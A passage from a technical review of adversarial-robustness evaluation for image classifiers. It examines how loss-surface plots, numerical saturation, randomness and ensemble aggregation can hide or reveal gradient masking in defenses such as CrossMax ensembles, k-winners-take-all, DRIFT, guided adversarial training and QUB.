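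The table gives robust accuracy on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles for classifiers trained on the larger set. "CE" is cross-entropy and "gap" is the modified loss. At a budget of 255/255 the attacker can replace the whole image, so any accuracy above zero means the attack failed.

| Classifier | 8/255, CE | 8/255, gap | 32/255, CE | 32/255, gap | 255/255, CE | 255/255, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
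| SVM | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN | 82.5% | 82.4% | 49.8% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 100% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 45.3% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | 30.4% | 0% | 64.7% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |
| CaiT | 100% | 100% | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Twins | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The new loss made the largest difference on the convolutional networks. For the SVM and CaiT, the two losses gave the same results, so the logit gap isn't a stronger objective in general.

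The counts of zero gradients closely match these results. On this SimpleCNN, 498 of the 500 marked bubbles had a zero first gradient, and 49.8 percent of all the images survived the cross-entropy attack at 32/255. On ResNet-20, 179 of the 1,000 images had a zero first gradient, and accuracy under ordinary PGD with cross-entropy was 16.6 percent at every budget. The attack probably never started on many of the surviving images.

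APGD with cross-entropy did even worse than PGD on ResNet-20, where accuracy under attack rose from 16.8 percent at 4/255 to 64.7 percent at 16/255. APGD takes larger steps when the budget is larger, so it may have jumped into regions where the network was saturated again. The ballot team did not test this explanation, but they noted that a random start might not solve the problem, because gradients can also be zero after the first step.

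A classifier with a zero gradient may still be robust. After the team trained ResNet-20 on clear bubbles only, iterative attacks with cross-entropy left its accuracy at 100 percent at every budget. Attacks with the modified loss reduced accuracy to 0 percent at 255/255 and 50.0 percent at 64/255, but left it at 100 percent at 8/255. At that budget, the network may have been robust even though its gradients were useless. FGSM with cross-entropy also reduced this network's accuracy to 0 percent at 255/255, which remains unexplained because it should be impossible with a zero gradient.

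With more than two classes, the logit difference ignores all but two of the logits. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, regard this as a weakness of both the DLR loss and Carlini and Wagner's loss. They keep cross-entropy but first multiply all the logits by t/Δ, where Δ is the current lead of the highest logit over the second-highest, treated as a constant. This sets the lead to t. To limit the relative rounding error, t should maximize the useful part of the gradient. With two classes, that part is proportional to t/(1 + exp(t)), which peaks at t ≈ 1.28. The paper reports stronger attacks with its choice of t than with cross-entropy, the DLR loss or Carlini and Wagner's loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

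This rescaled loss is unsuitable for plotting because it removes the quantity the plot is meant to show. With two classes and t = 1, the loss is 0.31 wherever the classifier is right and 1.31 wherever it is wrong.

### Replotting a flat surface

A plotting test for saturation is to draw the same slice again with the logit gap on the vertical axis. Neither Papernot's team nor the ballot team published a plot of the input loss surface, so this test is an inference from the arithmetic and from the success of logit-based attacks.

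Suppose an image has a gap of 98, and the gap falls by 15 for every brightness step along some adversarial direction. The budget is 8 steps.

| Change in brightness steps | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 98 | 68 | 38 | 8 | −22 |
| Standard 32-bit loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 | 22 |
| Exact loss | 3 × 10⁻⁴³ | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.0003 | 22 |

The loss plot is flat for more than half of the budget and then rises sharply. The logit gap declines steadily from the start and crosses zero after about 6.5 steps, where the prediction changes. The loss looked flat only because it had rounded to zero, and an attack on the logit gap would have had a usable slope at the original image.

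Switching to 64-bit arithmetic is a weaker test because it raises the first threshold only from 16.6 to 36.7, so the standard loss in this example would still be zero at the first three points. Barron and his coauthors avoid the threshold by computing ln(1 + x) without adding x to 1, which keeps the loss accurate until exp(−g) underflows. A loss of 10⁻³⁰ still looks like zero on a linear axis, but it is visible on a logarithmic one. Because ln L is almost exactly −g at large gaps, the logarithmic plot is the logit plot upside down.

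If the first axis came from a gradient that had rounded to zero, it has to be recomputed from the gradient of the logit gap before the slice is replotted. Every point along the old axis is the same image, so the plot would be flat along it whatever quantity it showed. The axis also has to be recomputed if only part of the gradient vanished, because some of its signs may be wrong.

The slope of the new plot means little without the height of the gap. If the gap starts at 98 and falls by 2 per brightness step, it is still 82 at the edge of a budget of 8 steps. Rounding flattened the loss in this case too, but the classifier is right along the whole line. If the gap barely changes anywhere on the slice, rounding did not create the flatness. This is consistent with robustness but does not prove it, because the gap may still fall steeply in a direction outside the slice.

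## A randomized ensemble defense: separating noise from the model's own surface

The classifiers in the previous sections are deterministic, but some defenses randomize their input, which adds noise to a plot of the loss. Researchers had to separate that noise from the shape of the loss surface when they tested a 2024 defense that had done well against AutoAttack.

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported a robust accuracy of about 72 percent on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. Both results used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and no adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 figure came from 128 test images, so its sampling error is about 4 points.

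### How the defense works

The defense makes four copies of each image, shrinks them to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, and enlarges them again. It adds random noise before and after the enlargement, shifts each copy by up to 3 pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The network receives all four copies as a single image with 12 colour channels instead of three.

Small linear classifiers then make predictions from the network's intermediate layers as well as its last one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack on the final prediction leaves most of the earlier layers still predicting the original class. An attacker would therefore have to fool many layers at once.

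A procedure called CrossMax combines these predictions. It first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits. Then, for each class, it subtracts the class's highest resulting score across the layers from all of that class's scores. The final score of a class is its k-th highest score across the layers, with k = 3 in the released code. This is meant to stop one overconfident layer from deciding the result.

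In an invented example with three layers and k = 2, an attack on a picture of a cat has fooled only the third layer.

| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 logits | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2 logits | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Layer 3 logits | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Mean of the layers | 3 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −4 |

The mean picks the car and CrossMax picks the cat. But CrossMax also hides information from the attacker. Raising the third layer's car logit from 20 to 30 changes none of the three final scores, so the gradient through that layer is zero. The car's score depends only on layer 1, so it doesn't change as the attacker makes progress in fooling layer 2. With the mean, all three layers contribute to the gradient.

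As the perturbation grows, a different layer can start to supply a class's score, which changes the gradient abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this to give the attacker a moving target. The score itself doesn't jump at the switch, so a plot would show only a kink in the surface, which is easy to overlook.

### Three plots of the same slice

Zhang and colleagues trained the defense with its released code and plotted its loss in three ways, each with one axis pointing toward an adversarial example. The surface was extremely spiky when the defense ran normally. Fixing the random draw made it much smoother, but it still had one pronounced local minimum. Averaging the loss over many draws smoothed the surface at a large scale but left small spikes.

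Comparing the first two plots isolates the effect of changing the random draw between grid points. Suppose the true loss rises by 0.05 from one grid point to the next, and the randomness gives each reading a standard deviation of 1. With fresh draws, the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. If the noise is normal, the difference has the correct sign only about 51 percent of the time. An attack that estimates the slope from single draws has a similar problem. Reusing one draw removes this noise because both readings then come from the same deterministic function.

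Any roughness that remains with a fixed draw comes from the network, including CrossMax, acting on that particular version of the input. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the re-evaluation, claims in the plot's caption that the smoother surface confirms that the model itself does not introduce gradient instabilities. That claim is too strong, since the main text notes a "significant local minimum" in the same plot. Changing draws can't have caused the minimum, but it might occur only with the draw that was fixed. Repeating the plot with several other fixed draws would show whether it does.

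Fixing the random draw is useful for diagnosis but gives the attacker the wrong target, because it reduces the defense to one of a very large number of classifiers, and the defense will probably never use that one again. A perturbation that fools it may fail on the next draw.

The averaged plot describes the defense as a whole. The corresponding attack averages gradients, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write it:

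∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] = E[∇ₓ f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f_rᵢ(x)

Here r stands for the defense's randomness and r₁ to rₙ are independent draws. Averaging n draws divides the noise by only √n. In the example above, the standard deviation of the difference between neighbouring points is √(2/n), so it takes 3,200 draws per point to make the rise of 0.05 twice that standard deviation.

The small spikes in the averaged plot could therefore be leftover noise or real features of the surface. Using four times as many draws would halve the noise but leave real features in place. Averaging over the same set of draws at every grid point instead, as *DRIFT* did, removes most of the noise between neighbouring points with far fewer draws.

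An averaged loss must also be read differently from an ordinary one. Suppose the defense gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 in nine draws out of ten and 0.0001 in the tenth. The average loss is about 1.02. With two classes and no randomness, a loss that high would mean the classifier was wrong, but this defense is right nine times out of ten. The plot should therefore also record the share of draws that the classifier gets right.

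The large-scale slope may explain one of the more persuasive arguments for the defense. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked their network with changes of up to 128/255, the results looked meaningful to people. One attack turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge through it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this suggested the gradients were working. But a gradient that produces meaningful changes over 128 brightness steps can still be useless within 8, where the small spikes matter more.

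### What the attack removed, and in what order

Zhang and colleagues then built an attack in stages. The table gives their results on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, with a budget of 8/255. Without an attack, accuracy was 88.9 percent.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Drop from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 7.8 points |
| Transfer from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 21.4 points |
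| Transfer with EOT | 27.5% | 5.1 points |
| Further tuning | 11.3% | 16.2 points |

For the transfer attack, they replaced CrossMax with a simple mean, ran PGD on this altered copy, and tested the resulting images on the full defense. The copy was much easier to fool, which could mean either that CrossMax adds real robustness or that it only hides the gradient. If the robustness were real, the full defense should have resisted images made on the copy. Many fooled it, so at least part of its apparent robustness came from masking.

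This was the largest single drop, and the three plots did not reveal its cause because they varied only the randomness and kept CrossMax in place. The local minimum in the fixed-draw plot may have been an effect of CrossMax, but the plot alone can't show that. A fourth plot, with the same draw but the mean in place of CrossMax, would have tested this.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also tried removing parts of CrossMax. In a lightly adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, accuracy under attack was 57.81 percent with the full procedure and 40.62 percent with a plain mean. They reasoned that masking would have caused a larger drop. However, they attacked each variant through its own gradients, and the random input could still obstruct both attacks. They did not try images made to attack one variant on the other, the test that exposed the masking.

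The order of the steps also affects how much each one seems to contribute. If some images resist attack until the attacker deals with both CrossMax and the randomness, whichever step comes second will seem to account for all the success on those images. The 500-step PGD attack also uses a new random draw at every step, so it averages over some of the randomness before EOT is added. The 5.1 points measure only what EOT added after the other changes. A fair comparison of the two causes would require testing each change alone and then both together.

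The ranking also differs on CIFAR-100. In the first version's results, replacing AutoAttack with 500-step PGD lowered accuracy from 47.9 to 34.6 percent. The transfer attack lowered it to 22.2 percent, a slightly smaller drop, and EOT then brought it to 19.5 percent.

A separate test showed that the original evaluation was too weak but did not identify the cause. Zhang and colleagues used a method by Zimmermann and others that gives the classifier a new final layer, trained so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. The original attack should then find one every time, but it succeeded in only 60 percent of cases. Its failures on the real defense were therefore poor evidence that no adversarial examples existed.

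### The bug in the first version

The first version of the re-evaluation reported much lower final accuracies than the table above, 3.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 percent on CIFAR-100, but some of the images behind those figures were far outside the budget. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to the code that repeated the attack in rounds. Each round limited its change to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image.

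The changes therefore accumulated. When Fort ran the code, the largest pixel change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. With the default of 20 rounds, it could reach 160/255. Zhang's team acknowledged the mistake in December 2024 and published corrected results, including the 11.3 percent in the table.

The first four accuracies in the table are the same in both versions because a single run of PGD stayed within the budget. The correction therefore doesn't change the evidence that CrossMax masks gradients. Comparing each finished image with the original would have caught the bug. The same check is useful before plotting, since an axis that points to an adversarial example provides little information about robustness if the example lies outside the budget.

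Fort maintains that the defense has some real robustness. He built a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of the network, attacked it within the budget, and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20 percent on CIFAR-100.

He also argues that some successful attacks should not count against the network, because the altered images fool people too. At a lecture, he showed the audience two such images with a short list of possible classes, and most people chose the same wrong answers as the network. Two low-resolution images and a restricted list are weak evidence, but the objection would matter if it held for many images, because the usual evaluation assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows.

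### A jagged surface without any randomness

Fixing the random draw would do nothing for a defense called k-winners-take-all, whose surface is jagged by design. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced the usual activation function, which sets negative values in a layer to zero, with one that keeps only the k largest values:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise

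A tiny change in the image can alter which values k-winners-take-all keeps. Suppose two units have values 1.01 and 1.00, k is 1, and the next layer multiplies them by 3 and −2. The output is 3.03. If the two values swap, it becomes −2.02, although neither unit has changed by more than 0.01. The output itself therefore jumps, unlike with CrossMax, which causes sudden changes in the slope.

Xiao and his coauthors proved that in a randomly initialized layer, such changes become denser as the layer gets wider. They also plotted the ten logits of a network during a 100-step PGD attack. The logits jumped around as the perturbation grew, while those of an ordinary network changed smoothly and the attack succeeded. They presented the jumps as the reason the defense works. They said they aimed to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated", which is close to a definition of gradient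 masking.

Tramèr and colleagues say the activation function was designed to mask gradients, and the defense is one of thirteen they circumvented. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), their attack used PGD with 400 iterations and estimated the gradient by averaging. The network has no randomness of its own, so the averaging was presumably over small changes to the input.

If a loss surface stays rough when the random draw is fixed, replotting it on a finer grid can help identify the cause. The bumps of the logit-paired networks should turn into gentle slopes once the grid points are close enough, but a jump in a k-winners-take-all network keeps its full height at any grid spacing.

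### Compression defenses: rough surfaces and a claim of real robustness

*Keep It Real* also shows a rough loss surface without randomness. It tests defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The compression is meant to discard the attacker's changes. The compression models in the study are deterministic, so its plots needed neither fixed random draws nor averaging.

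Räber and his coauthors studied realism, meaning how closely the reconstructions resemble natural images as a group. A realistic model generates plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, to replace what compression removed. One of their models, CRDR, has a setting for realism, so they could compare two versions of the same defense on ImageNet.

They plotted the loss for the classifier alone and for CRDR at low and high realism. Both CRDR surfaces were much rougher than the classifier's, with a standard deviation of 0.3343 at low realism and 0.3156 at high realism, compared with 0.0544 for the classifier alone. High realism made the attack less successful than low realism without making the surface rougher, so they argued that its advantage was not due to masking. The table gives robust accuracy on 5,000 images under a PGD attack with access to the full defense.

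| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

Accuracy is higher at high realism than at low realism for every number of attack steps. Part of this difference comes from accuracy on unaltered images, which was 62.0 percent at high realism and 46.1 percent at low realism. But that doesn't explain all of it, because at 4/255 the 400-step attack left 31 percent of the initial accuracy at high realism and only 17 percent at low realism.

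The plots support the argument less strongly than the attacks do. A standard deviation measures how widely the loss varies, not how rough the surface is. A straight ramp from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29, close to the values for CRDR, and it would be ideal for a gradient attack. Equally rough surfaces can also mislead an attack to different degrees.

Attacks with substitute gradients test the claim more directly. Räber and his coauthors trained a second network to imitate the compression model, then ran the real defense forwards and computed gradients through the imitation. Against Hyperprior, an older compression model, ordinary PGD at 8/255 left accuracy at 78.7 percent, but the imitation's gradients reduced it to 0.02 percent. Replacing Hyperprior's own gradient with random numbers made almost no difference to PGD, so that gradient had been useless to the attack.

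The true gradients of CRDR at high realism, by contrast, were useful to the attacker. At 8/255, an attack using them reduced accuracy to 23.9 percent in 10 steps, while one using the imitation reached 26.6 percent in 100. At 16/255, the imitation did better, leaving 8.0 percent accuracy compared with 13.9, and Räber and his coauthors saw this as a sign of increased masking at large budgets. The unequal number of steps is a simpler explanation, because in their separate test of step counts, PGD with the true gradients and 100 steps reduced accuracy at 16/255 to 2.5 percent.

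Some masking remains, and realism may add a little. At 8/255, gradients from a less realistic setting of CRDR reduced the high-realism version's accuracy to 21.2 percent, compared with 24.3 percent for its own gradients. At low realism, no other setting's gradients produced a stronger attack than the model's own. When the defense compressed an image several times, the best attack computed its gradients through fewer rounds of compression than the defense used, which the study also attributes to masking.

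The evidence shows that high realism makes this defense harder to attack with the methods tried so far. It is less certain how much of the remaining accuracy is real robustness. The study compares CRDR's 35.9 percent at 4/255 with 33.2 percent for an adversarially trained network, but both figures come from ten-step attacks, and CRDR lost almost half of its accuracy under a 400-step attack. Adding CRDR to eleven already robust networks lowered each one's accuracy under attack.

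## Smooth plots offered as evidence of robustness

A rough loss surface gives researchers a reason to attack a defense harder. Several teams have published smooth surfaces as evidence that a defense does not mask its gradients, or even that it is robust, but these are different claims. On a smooth surface, the gradient at one step is still useful at the next, so a failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness than it would be on a rough surface. However, the loss can still be high on a smooth surface. If it climbs steadily from 0.1 at the image to 5 at the edge of the budget, the plot is smooth, but the classifier is wrong well before the edge. A plot supports even the weaker claim about masking only for the directions, range and loss function it shows.

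### Feature scattering

Ordinary adversarial training changes each image separately, in whatever direction raises the loss on its label. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, changed a whole batch together and ignored the labels, which they hoped would avoid label leaking. Their training attack maximizes a distance between the original images xᵢ and the altered images x′ⱼ:

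D = min over T of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ · (1 − cos(f(xᵢ), f(x′ⱼ)))

Here f gives the logits, and T sets how much of each original image to match with each altered one. D is the smallest total distance any matching can give. The attack takes one signed gradient step of size ε from a random start. The network then trains on the altered images with strong label smoothing.

The table gives accuracy at a budget of 8/255. "Margin" is PGD with Carlini and Wagner's logit-based loss instead of cross-entropy. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

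| Data set and training | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Margin, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 85.7% | 44.9% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| CIFAR-10, feature scattering | 90.0% | 70.5% | 68.6% | 60.6% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 59.9% | 22.6% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-100, feature scattering | 73.9% | 47.2% | 46.2% | 30.6% |
| SVHN, PGD training | 93.9% | 47.9% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
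| SVHN, feature scattering | 96.2% | 62.9% | 52.0% | 50.8% |

The choice of attack hardly affects the accuracy of the PGD-trained networks, but it does affect that of the feature-scattering networks. Changing the loss lowers their accuracy by 15.6 points on CIFAR-100, and running 80 more steps lowers it by 10.9 points on SVHN. Accuracy that varies this much between standard attacks will probably fall further under stronger ones. Even combining the two attacks in the table could reduce it more than either does alone. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* points out that different attacks can succeed on different images, so AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives every attack in the ensemble.

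Zhang and Wang plotted loss surfaces for an ordinary network, a PGD-trained network and their own. The axes are an adversarial direction and a Rademacher vector, and all the surfaces show the loss around a natural image. In the accompanying text, they call the surfaces only "another level of comparison" and draw no conclusion from their shape. But the plots come directly after the claim that training had avoided the degenerate minimum described by Tramèr and his coauthors.

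The claim that the feature-scattering network does not mask its gradients rests on transferred attacks. Its accuracy was 88.7 percent on 100-step PGD examples made on an undefended network and 81.0 percent on those made on a second feature-scattering network. Attacks using the defended network's own gradients lowered accuracy further than either, whereas the adversarially trained Inception v3 was hurt more by transferred examples. But examples from iterative attacks often transfer badly, and a second network trained the same way may also mask its gradients.

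In a more worrying control experiment, they trained a network with random noise instead of feature scattering and kept all other settings the same. This network was not trained on adversarial examples, yet it classified 29.9 percent of images correctly against 20-step PGD, compared with 0.0 percent for the ordinary network. With 100 steps, its accuracy fell to 18.3 percent. Label smoothing may explain this, since Summers and Dinneen saw a similar pattern with label smoothing alone. If so, the smoothing may also have inflated the accuracy of the feature-scattering network.

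The plot added little to these results and could not show why the margin loss worked so much better than cross-entropy. A more useful plot would have shown both losses along the path of a successful margin attack, for an image on which PGD had failed.

### DRIFT: a plot hundreds of times smaller than the budget

Guesmi and Shafique argue explicitly from a smooth plot in *DRIFT*. Their defense puts four small trainable filters in front of an ImageNet classifier whose weights stay fixed. Each image passes through one filter, chosen at random. Training pushes the gradients through different filters apart by penalizing measures similar to

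Γ = cos²(gᵢ, gⱼ)

where gᵢ and gⱼ are the input gradients through filters i and j. Guesmi and Shafique distinguish this from gradient masking because the gradients diverge instead of disappearing.

One perturbation can work against two filters even when their gradients are at right angles, where the squared cosine is smallest. If four gradients have equal length and are all at right angles to one another, their sum has a cosine of ½ with each. A small step along the sum therefore raises the loss through all four filters, at half the rate of the best step against any single one. The paper's theorem limits how well a perturbation made on one filter transfers to the others, but it does not cover a perturbation made on all of them.

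The plot covers ±3/255 along two random orthonormal directions, and the average loss changes by about 0.00004 to 0.00005 over the square. Guesmi and Shafique describe the surface as smooth and nearly planar, and conclude that, on this test, the defense does not rely on obfuscated gradients.

"Orthonormal" means that the directions are at right angles and each has a Euclidean length of 1, and the paper mentions no further scaling. At the end of one axis, the root-mean-square change to a pixel value is then

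(3/255) / √d

where d is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, this is 0.054/255. An ImageNet image at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the change is only 0.0077/255. Even at the corners of the square it is 0.011/255, less than 1/350 of the 4/255 budget in the attacks. Saving the image in an ordinary eight-bit format would normally erase the change.

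The small change in loss fits this reading. In a separate test, the median length of the gradient was 1.67. The slope along a random unit vector would typically be about 0.004 (1.67/√150,528), so the loss would change by about 0.0001 across the square. With sign vectors, the change would be almost 400 times larger.

At this scale, even the toy surface from the first section looks straight, although FGSM fails completely on it. Over the first 0.0077 brightness steps along the gradient, the surface differs from a straight line by less than 1 percent. The *DRIFT* plot shows that the average loss has no visible jumps very close to one image and has not rounded to a constant, but it cannot show how the loss behaves at a distance where an attack could succeed.

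The plot also hides the randomness that the attacker faces. Each grid point averages 128 draws, while the main attacks averaged only five per step. More draws made PGD much stronger on ViT-B/16, one of the four classifiers in the study:

| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

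At the two larger budgets, accuracy still fell by about 6 points between 10 and 20 draws, so the true accuracy is probably lower. If the defense picks each filter with equal probability, five random draws miss at least one of the four filters 77 percent of the time. An attacker could instead compute the exact average gradient by running each filter once, which takes four passes instead of five.

The paper's comparison with other defenses emphasizes an even weaker attack, which replaces the filter's gradient with that of the identity function. This technique is meant for components that have no usable gradient, but the filters are differentiable, so the substitution only makes the gradient less accurate. On ViT-B/16, accuracy was 64.17 percent under this attack and 56.74 percent under the attack that used the true gradients.

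Guesmi and Shafique also compared the slope predicted by the gradient with the slope measured from two nearby loss values, again along random unit vectors. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they considered small. But the slope in these directions is typically only about 0.004, so a gradient of zero would have produced a mismatch of similar size. Dividing the mismatch by the slope would have shown that it was not small.

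The paper's most informative test for masking varies the number of draws. It shows that part of the measured robustness came from a poor gradient estimate, which the smooth plot gave no sign of.

### Guided adversarial training and a smoother attack loss

How smooth a surface looks also depends on which loss goes on the vertical axis. In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues designed a loss for attackers that is easier to climb:

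L = max over j ≠ y of pⱼ(x′) − p_y(x′) + λ · ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖²

Here p gives the class probabilities, x is the original image and x′ the altered one. The first two terms measure how far the best wrong class is ahead of the correct one. The last term rewards any change in the probabilities. Its weight λ starts at 50 and falls to zero over the first 25 of 100 steps, so the remaining steps use only the first two terms. The last term's gradient is zero at the original image, but the attack starts away from it, with each pixel value shifted up or down at random by the full budget.

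They illustrate the idea with a function of one variable:

h(x) = 1 − x(x − 2)(x + 1)²

An attack that starts at x = −2 and climbs in small steps stops at the peak at x = −1, where h is 1. A higher peak, where h is 5.85, lies at x = 1.37. Adding (x + 2)², the squared distance from the start, removes the first peak, and the sum rises all the way to x = 1.70. As the weight of the extra term falls to zero, the maximum moves back to x = 1.37. With images, the extra term measures distance between probabilities instead of pixels, so it is not guaranteed to remove a peak.

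Sriramanan and colleagues plotted the loss of the same FGSM-trained network twice over the same kind of plane, once with the margin loss and once with the guided loss at λ = 25. The guided loss gave the smoother surface. In other plots, the guided loss also looked smoother than cross-entropy on an FGSM-trained network, a PGD-trained network and a network trained with their own defense. The difference was largest for the FGSM-trained network.

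The FGSM-trained ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 0.00 percent under 20-step PGD, so the smoother surface came from the loss rather than from robustness, and it helps the attacker. The squared distance between two sets of probabilities can be as large as 2, so at λ = 25 the extra term can reach 50, while the margin stays between −1 and 1. The height of such a plot therefore mostly shows how far the probabilities have moved, and the classifier can still be right at a high point.

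The same paper introduces a defense, guided adversarial training (GAT), which uses a similar loss to make single-step examples and penalizes the change in probabilities during training. The trained network's cross-entropy surface was smooth, and Sriramanan and colleagues wrote that this verified the absence of gradient masking. They also had evidence beyond the plot. The table shows results for ResNet-18 networks at a budget of 8/255. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

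| Training | CIFAR-10, PGD, 500 steps | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, PGD, 500 steps | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM (Wong and others) | 46.03% | 43.12% | 27.22% | 20.66% |
| GAT | 53.08% | 47.30% | 37.46% | 28.92% |
| PGD, multi-step | 46.96% | 44.57% | 36.56% | 32.98% |

GAT was more robust than the other single-step method on every measure. On CIFAR-10, its lead over PGD training shrank from 6.1 points under the PGD attack to 2.7 under AutoAttack. On ImageNet-100, a lead of 0.9 points became a deficit of 4.1.

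More PGD steps or restarts would not have revealed this. On CIFAR-10, going from 500 to 1,000 steps left accuracy at 53.04 percent, and up to 1,000 restarts lowered it only from 53.2 to 52.1 percent on a subset of 1,000 images. PGD had apparently converged, as expected on a smooth surface, but to an accuracy almost six points too high. Changing the loss lowered accuracy much further, to 47.76 percent with the guided attack alone. A smooth cross-entropy plot therefore cannot show that cross-entropy is the right loss for the attack.

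The other attacks support the claim that GAT does not hide its gradients, at least on CIFAR-10. Square Attack left 53.62 percent accuracy and SPSA left 56.59 percent, so the attacks without gradients were less effective than the guided attack. Sriramanan and colleagues also attacked GAT with several versions of its own training loss, and none lowered its accuracy below 47.76 percent. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* later reports 47.96 percent under AutoAttack for a GAT-trained ResNet-18, close to the original result. Given these results, the smooth plot of GAT is a plausible illustration, but the case for the defense would be just as strong without it. The paired plots of the FGSM-trained network contribute more, because they suggest why the new attack works.

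### QUB: flatness as a measure of robustness

You and Lee make a stronger claim in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, where they write that a flatter landscape "implies greater robustness". Their method, QUB, replaces the usual adversarial training loss with an upper bound on it:

L_QUB = L(z) + (z′ − z) · ∇L(z) + ¼ · ‖z′ − z‖²

Here z and z′ are the logits for the original and the altered image, and ∇L(z) is the gradient with respect to the logits. The bound holds because the curvature of cross-entropy in the logits never exceeds ½. Suppose a two-class network's logits are 1.1 and −1.1, and an attack moves each by 1 towards the other. The loss rises from 0.11 to 0.60, which is below the bound of 0.80.

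The last term is the adversarial logit pairing penalty with a weight of ¼, so QUB has the same weakness. It limits the loss only at the altered image that the training attack finds.

You and Lee plotted the loss for two ResNet-18 networks, one trained with FGSM-CKPT alone and the other with QUB added. FGSM-CKPT, a method by Kim, Lee and Lee, chooses among several step sizes along the attack direction. The plots cover a single CIFAR-10 image, from 0 to 8/255 along the gradient and a random direction. In a second version, the colours show whether the prediction is correct. The surface is much flatter with QUB, and You and Lee conclude that QUB makes the network robust to attacks not used in training. One image and one random direction are far too little evidence for that conclusion.

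Their attack results are better evidence than the plots. The table gives accuracy without QUB and with QUB used throughout training. PGD uses 50 steps and 10 restarts. FGSM-UAP is a single-step method that starts from perturbations shared by many images.

| Base method | PGD | PGD with QUB | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with QUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-CKPT | 37.42% | 42.54% | 37.22% | 41.53% |
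| FGSM-UAP | 51.83% | 52.77% | 47.75% | 47.76% |
| Random-start FGSM | 44.66% | 41.54% | 43.34% | 38.48% |
| PGD training | 51.82% | 53.39% | 48.33% | 49.91% |

For FGSM-CKPT, the flatter plot comes with a real improvement under AutoAttack. With FGSM-UAP, the gain under PGD disappears. With random-start FGSM, QUB makes the network less robust and lowers its accuracy on unaltered images from 84.32 to 71.13 percent. You and Lee suggest that the training attack found poor examples and that QUB then smoothed the loss in uninformative or misleading regions. If they are right, training can smooth the loss surface without making the network more robust, which contradicts how they generally interpret flatness.

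Because a plot of one sample gives a limited view, You and Lee also measured curvature on 1,000 test images. For each image they computed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss surface bends most. The averages were generally smaller with QUB, so the plotted image is unlikely to have been an unusually favorable example.

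The eigenvalue still describes the surface only at the image. It does not include the slope, so a steep but straight rise to a misclassification would score as flat. A measure that records only the largest positive value could also miss a ridge, because where the loss rises and then falls along the FGSM path, the surface bends downwards and the second derivative is negative.

A small eigenvalue can also result from the classifier's high confidence. If there are two classes and the logit gap falls at a constant rate r along some direction, the curvature of the loss in that direction is r² · p · (1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. The curvature is 0.09 · r² at p = 0.9 but only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ · r² at a logit gap of 20, even though the gap falls just as fast. QUB probably does not flatten the loss in this way, since its last term discourages large changes in the logits,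 but checking would require reporting the logit gaps along with the eigenvalues.

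## Why a slice of one or two dimensions can mislead

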